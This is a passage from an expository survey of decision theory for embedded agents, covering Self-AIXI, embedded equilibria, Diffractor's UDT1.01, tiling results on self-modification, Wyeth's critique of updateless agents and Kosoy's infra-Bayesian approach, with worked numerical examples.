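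Full planning takes a lot of computation. A k-step planner reduces this by learning a policy instead of working out the best response in full. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent, illustrates the one-step case. It picks the next action with the highest expected return, assuming its later actions will follow its self-model. As these improved choices accumulate in its record, the self-model can learn to predict them, and the agent's next improvement builds on the updated self-model.

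How far the agent plans ahead can matter a great deal at first. In the earlier two-room example, where only the right-hand room has a move that always succeeds, an agent whose self-model predicts random moves goes left if it plans only its first move, but right if it also plans its second. Self-AIXI has been shown to approach AIXI's behaviour over time, but only under further assumptions, including that its self-model comes to predict its actual policy.

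### What the convergence theorem covers

The main theorem about learning assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own way of choosing. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts of its whole future, both actions and percepts, converge on the true probabilities. The universe doesn't have to be stable or repetitive, so the theorem covers worlds full of agents that are still learning. The total error is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the true universe's prior weight, so an agent whose prior favours simple universes learns a simple one quickly.

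However, the theorem covers only what actually happens, not what would follow from actions the agent never takes. In a daily five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent cares only about each day's money and gives 90% to the true universe, where it always takes the $5. In two other universes it picks a bill at random each day. The $10 bill turns out to be worthless in one of these, which has a weight of 6%, and pays in full in the other, which has 4%. Only these two universes say anything about taking the $10, so its expected value is

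(0.06 × $0 + 0.04 × $10) / 0.10 = $4.

The agent takes the $5. The two universes then lose weight at the same rate, so the estimate stays at $4 forever, while the agent grows more certain, correctly, that it will take the $5. A more patient agent might take the $10 once to test that estimate, unless it feared that a bad result would be permanent. The grain-of-truth condition holds throughout, so it does not rule out the kind of error that Garrabrant's wealthy trader causes in a logical inductor.

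Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can to its own beliefs. The agents need additional conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium, in which those beliefs also reflect how similar the agents really are. Both equilibria allow twins to cooperate, which a Nash equilibrium does not.

The condition is hard to satisfy when two agents model each other, because each agent's best policy has to be among the other's hypotheses. Adding a missing policy to one agent's hypotheses changes that agent's forecasts and so its own best policy, which may then be missing from the other's hypotheses. AIXI has this problem too, because its hypothesis class excludes environments that contain another AIXI, which are too hard to compute.

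Earlier researchers solved the problem for agents that stand outside their environment by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to embedded agents. They also prove that a second construction exists, a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective version of AIXI because a procedure can produce approximations that converge to such an oracle. But they consider its unlimited computation a serious defect and don't know how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

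### How similarity enters the forecasts

The prior also gives the agent a reason to expect others to resemble it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe containing two copies takes only slightly more, because the description just adds an instruction to use the program twice. A universe containing that agent and an unrelated one of the same length takes about 2,000 bits, so the prior gives each such universe far less weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this kind of prior there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, so learning about one tells the agent something about the other. In practice, agents might be similar because they share an origin, as with several AIs built on one base model, or because different agents found the same solution to a task.

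This guarantees some correlation, but not necessarily enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the two players' choices match with probability m, cooperating in the dilemma above has an expected value of 2m and defecting has an expected value of 3 − 2m, so the agent cooperates only if its evidence of similarity puts m above 75%.

### UDT1.01

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series aims for an updateless agent that, unlike UDT 1.1, doesn't search over every policy. *UDT1.01* explains why the environment must be restricted in some way. For any policy, one can invent a world that rewards only that policy and punishes every departure from it, and no agent could learn to do well in all such worlds.

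Diffractor's main idea is to start from a forecast of the agent's own policy and ask how a small change in one action would affect expected utility. The agent then takes whichever action it would gain most by choosing slightly more often. For instance, suppose it can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready, and the monster is ready with probability p, the probability that the agent fights. The expected utility is

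0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. When the agent's forecast of p is below 1/4, fighting slightly more often would help, so it fights. When the forecast is above 1/4, it plays safe. An accurate forecast should therefore settle near 1/4, much as the price of the self-referential sentence χ settles near 50 cents.

This saves a lot of computation when the effect of changing one action does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere, or can be treated as if it does not. By the estimates in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent then has to track about |A| × |O|^(2n) numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of signals and n the number of steps. With two actions, two signals and ten steps, that is about two million numbers, whereas the number of possible policies has more than 300 digits. If the agent tracks only the effects on its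 own expected utility, it needs about |A| × |O|^n numbers, or 2,048 in this example. That count still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations together could reduce it further, but Diffractor had no principled way to do this.

Making small improvements can also leave the agent with a poor policy. In the coin game where both answers must match, the agent can get stuck saying "$10", as UDT 1.0 can. Diffractor accepts that the method may miss the best policy, but expects getting stuck to matter less when there are very many ways to change a policy.

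An action can affect what happens next, whether the agent gets into its present situation, and what happens in cases that did not occur. *UDT1.01* evaluates ordinary effects on the future using the agent's current beliefs. It evaluates effects on other cases, such as Omega's payment on heads, using the beliefs of the latest version of the agent that did not yet know which case would occur. An earlier version would prefer to wait and learn more, and a later one would see no reason to care about heads. This offers an answer to Demski's question of how early an agent should choose its policy. Effects on the future can still outweigh the chosen version's wishes if they prove much larger than that version expected.

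Waiting to choose is usually better than committing early because a later choice can use more information. Diffractor argues that logical inductors eventually reach this conclusion, assuming that the agent doesn't expect more from committing to an action now than it expects its later self to estimate for that action. This assumption can fail in Chicken, where a simple-minded rival might notice an early commitment but be unable to predict what the agent would decide later. *UDT1.01* therefore adds a correction for cases where the agent expects its later self to overlook the advantage of committing early.

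Diffractor reports a proof that, whatever mixture of algorithms an agent uses, adding a little more *UDT1.01* helps at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm. The proof depends on assumptions that Diffractor finds worryingly strong, and attempts to use a logical inductor to supply the agent's beliefs failed.

### When an agent would keep its own rule

Demski and colleagues set aside how an updateless agent would get its beliefs and ask whether the agent would want to change its decision rule. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to remove it from itself or its successors. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that had to prove their actions were acceptable, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Their 2025 results, presented as sketches, use expected utility instead.

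In one model, some actions modify the agent by fixing its response to another observation. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits instead of actually soldering them. Any self-modifying policy therefore has the same outward behaviour as a policy that uses these counterparts and includes the new responses from the start. If a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, the two policies have equal utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

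Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later decision. Powerful agents will have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises. A more useful theorem would cover an agent that cannot predict its later decisions.

UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it considers one response at a time. It has no reason to modify itself under a coordination assumption: whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The matching coin game violates this assumption. Saying "$20" on both sides is the best policy, but "$20" can look worse than "$10" when the agent considers each answer separately. An agent in that position would gain by rewriting itself as UDT 1.1. The assumption also comes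 close to supposing that the agent's decisions are good, which a theorem about trust should explain.

A further theorem replaces this condition with five more specific ones.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response can't itself be a self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as pretending to modify it and having the new response anyway |
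| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects "whatever turns out to be best" to do at least as well as the best action it can identify now |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response it will later choose separately is also best in combination with its present choice |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 |

Suppose a robot can rewire itself on Monday so that it will take the coast road on Tuesday. The argument that it gains nothing by doing so has three steps:

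1. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and being a robot that takes the coast road anyway.
2. By faith in joint argmax, taking whichever road turns out to be best is worth at least as much as taking the coast road.
3. By the last two assumptions, the robot will take the best road on Tuesday if it leaves its circuits alone.

The robot needs to know how good its choice will be, but not which road it will take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding it. The agent must also reason about its own future probabilities, which is difficult without contradiction. The limit on self-modification is also severe, though they expect that one could relax it. The conclusion is only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may still be indifferent to doing so.

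Logical induction supplies some of the reasoning about oneself that these theorems need, but a logical inductor has no probabilities for sentences that describe its entire current state of belief. Such a sentence lists all of the inductor's current probabilities, so it is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability so far. This is a problem for an updateless agent because, if thinking counts as a source of information, the agent's "observation" is its entire state of belief, and its policy must specify an action for each such state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification called Bayesian logical induction, which extends the probabilities to these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would then allow a version of UDT 1.0.

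### Paying for other universes

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025), Wyeth questions whether designers should want an agent that tiles from the start. The usual argument is that if agents would rewrite themselves to stop updating, designers may as well build them that way. Wyeth accepts that a capable agent may want to stop updating on *future* observations, but sees no strong reason for the agent to ignore what it already knows.

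In his example, a predictor tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have refused the $10. Refusing is worth $500 on average and accepting is worth $5, so an agent that hears of the offer before the toss would do well to commit to refusing. If it learns of the offer when it already knows the coin landed tails, its best option seems to be to take the $10.

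A UDT agent with a very broad prior refuses in both cases, and Wyeth thinks its designers should object. They know a good deal about which universe they live in, but the agent keeps making sacrifices for the sake of universes they know are not theirs. It does so however much evidence accumulates, because it never updates its prior. Wyeth calls this a failure of alignment and says the agent is in a sense not corrigible (open to correction by its designers). The objection would remain even if someone solved the problem of logical uncertainty.

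He also expects such agents would often fail before becoming powerful. A new agent that can edit its own code will usually damage itself, and one that makes commitments before learning about its world will make bad ones. He would have agents update at least until they know more than their designers. Designers could do this by preventing them from modifying themselves, or by giving them a prior that makes them wary of doing so. He suggests that people who want to follow UDT apply it from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know today.

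The objection is strongest against a prior over all mathematical structures, which Dai had suggested as a default. It is much weaker against a UDT agent whose prior already includes what its designers know, and Wyeth's own advice to people is a version of this approach. The designers would still have to express their knowledge as a prior, and Wyeth doubts that anyone can fully specify an objective prior over all possible universes.

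### The infra-Bayesian route

Wyeth's preferred safeguard is a guarantee that an agent will come to perform well in its actual environment. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism looks for guarantees of this kind while keeping much of UDT's behaviour. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a single probability for everything. As *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains, it can consider a set of environments, each of which responds only to its actions, and choose the policy with the best worst case:

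value of a policy = the lowest expected utility it gets in any environment in the set.

The set of environments can represent a predictor because which environment is worst can depend on the agent's whole policy. For counterfactual mugging, the set can contain two environments, one where Omega predicts that the agent will pay and one where Omega predicts that it will refuse. Adding an imaginary prize of $1,000,000 for doing the opposite of what Omega predicts represents Omega's perfect accuracy, because the worst case is then always the one where Omega is right.

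After an observation, the agent keeps three things for each environment: the probability of reaching its present situation, a description of what may happen from then on, and the expected utility contributed by the cases where it did not reach that situation. If the coin has landed tails, the probability is 1/2. The contribution from heads is 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega expected the agent to pay, and zero otherwise.

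| Choice after tails | Omega expected payment | Omega expected refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1/2 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 1/2 × $1,000,000 + $5,000 = $505,000 | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays. Its figures are the same after the toss as before, so it never wants to commit itself in advance. It updates, but its update rule keeps the cases that ordinary updating discards, so it makes the same choices as an updateless agent.

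Kosoy argues that work on learning agents, including infra-Bayesian ones, has made real progress on the problems that UDT ran into, but grants that these problems are still open. In Kosoy's view, the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations are largely right, although none of the old attempts to formalise it is right.

This approach has its own assumptions. The agent must know what its policy does in situations that did not arise, or at least the expected utility from them. It must also plan for the worst case within each set of environments, so a badly chosen set can make it too cautious. If a set contains one environment where a bet wins $1,000 and another where it loses $1, the agent declines the bet, however unlikely the loss may seem. A guarantee of learning also requires a class of environments that an agent can learn. That class must exclude worlds that demand one exact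 policy in every possible situation, and someone has to decide what it should include.
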